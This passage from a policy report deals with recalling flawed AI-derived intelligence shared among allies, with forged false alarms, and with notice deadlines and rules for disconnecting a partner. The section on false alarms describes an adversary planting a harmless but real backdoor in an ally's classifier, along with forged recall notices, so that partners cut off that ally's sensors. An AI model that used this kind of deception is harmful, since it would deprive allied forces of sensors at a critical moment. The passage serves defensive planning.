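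Secrecy rules can obstruct a recall even when A is willing to issue one. Under originator control, the country that produced a report decides who else may have it, so B must ask A before passing A's report to C. If B may use the information but not reveal its origin, B might attribute it in its own assessment only to "a partner service." If A later withdraws the report, C can't tell that the withdrawal affects B's assessment, and A may not know that C has the assessment.

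B can still withdraw its own product and tell C to do the same with anything based on it. This passes the recall along the chain without naming A, but every country has to act, and C may resist deleting a useful report without knowing why. A recall would be quicker with the anonymous source numbers described in the previous chapter. A could announce that source 117 is no longer valid, and every partner could search for that number.

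Originator control also helps with recalls. If partners always ask A before they pass something on, A's record of those requests is a list of who holds copies.

### False alarms as a weapon

An enemy could gain from too many warnings as well as from silence. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues that AI gives rivals new ways to set allies against each other. Members protect their data unevenly, so a rival can attack the one with the weakest defences. Flawed data from that country can then affect operations across the alliance.

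He also argues that allies always worry that a partner will abandon them or draw them into an unwanted war, and that a rival can feed these fears with a forged video of a leader questioning the alliance. A rival can also confuse troops with a fake order or satellite image. Multinational staffs are easier to deceive because officers may not know their partners' procedures and have little time to check. Even when a forgery fails, governments lose time finding out what their allies really intend.

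False alarms about corrupted data would fit Lin-Greenberg's argument well, though he doesn't discuss them. An enemy might be able to remove A's sensors from the network just by forging a recall notice, without corrupting the sensors. Signatures and a telephone call would expose a crude forgery, so a more careful attacker could plant a real but harmless backdoor in A's classifier and let B find it. B would then have good reason to wonder what else was wrong. If B insisted on a six-day trial, it would lose A's labels for those six days.

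A false alarm could do much more harm on the first morning of an attack, because it would take away sensors when the allies most need them. In his interview with Manea, Rosenberg says he plans against a Russian attack that would move quickly and seize territory before the allies can decide together. The same warning might also lead one government to disconnect but not another. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 40 per cent of respondents in Poland trusted AI, but only 21 per cent in Canada. The survey asked the public, not officers.

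His article is theoretical and offers no case in which AI forgeries split an alliance. Allies have also survived serious intelligence failures. The United States, Britain and Germany kept sharing intelligence after Curveball. The more realistic danger is probably a few days of confusion, which could still matter a great deal at the start of a war.

### Notice periods, exercises and disconnection rules

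An agreed deadline for warning partners would make it harder for an ally to justify staying silent. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers organisations in important civilian sectors, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant cyber incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. In the example, the partners use 50 of A's identifications each day and build 100 products a day on them, so a warning after one day instead of three would leave them 200 fewer products to review.

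The deadline has to start when A suspects a fault, because otherwise A could delay it by not investigating. But this means more false alarms, so partners should respond to early warnings with mild measures, such as marking A's labels as doubtful. A deadline also doesn't help with faults that A hasn't noticed or believes nobody else will find.

Lin-Greenberg recommends formal agreements because clearly defined duties leave members fewer excuses for backing out. He points to the 1946 agreement in which Britain and the United States agreed to share intercepted communications continuously and without being asked. That is an encouraging precedent for sharing secrets, but a government may find a duty to admit its mistakes harder to meet.

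He also suggests cryptographic methods that let a fusion centre compute a result from several countries' data without seeing any of it. This would reduce the fear of exposing secrets, but it could make a recall much harder because the centre couldn't inspect the inputs to find whose data caused a wrong result. The countries would need to keep signed copies of their own inputs and agree on when an investigator may open them.

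Joint exercises are easier to arrange, and Lin-Greenberg values them as a safe place to test procedures. The organisers could plant a harmless fault in one country's system, then measure how long that country takes to report it and how many copies of the resulting errors its partners find. Another trial should use a false warning, which would show officers whether they disconnect too readily. Governments could also practise admitting a fault when doing so does them no harm, but an exercise can't reproduce the pressure to hide a real one.

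Disconnection rules would settle in advance who may block what, and for how long. NATO has delegated authority before when time was short. In 1978, it concluded that it might have only four days, instead of a week, to decide how to respond to preparations for a Soviet attack, and it let senior commanders order some defensive measures without waiting for governments. Lin-Greenberg warns that delegating to junior commanders is risky because they may act in ways their governments don't want, and because deceivers may have more people to target.

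A narrow rule would limit both risks. For example, a duty officer could block the labels from one model for six hours, but could not disconnect a country. Extending the block would require a national commander's approval and evidence from a second source. This would keep a single forged warning from removing A's radars for a week. If the block expired, the labels should return with a visible warning and should not be able to trigger an engagement, because the fault might be real.
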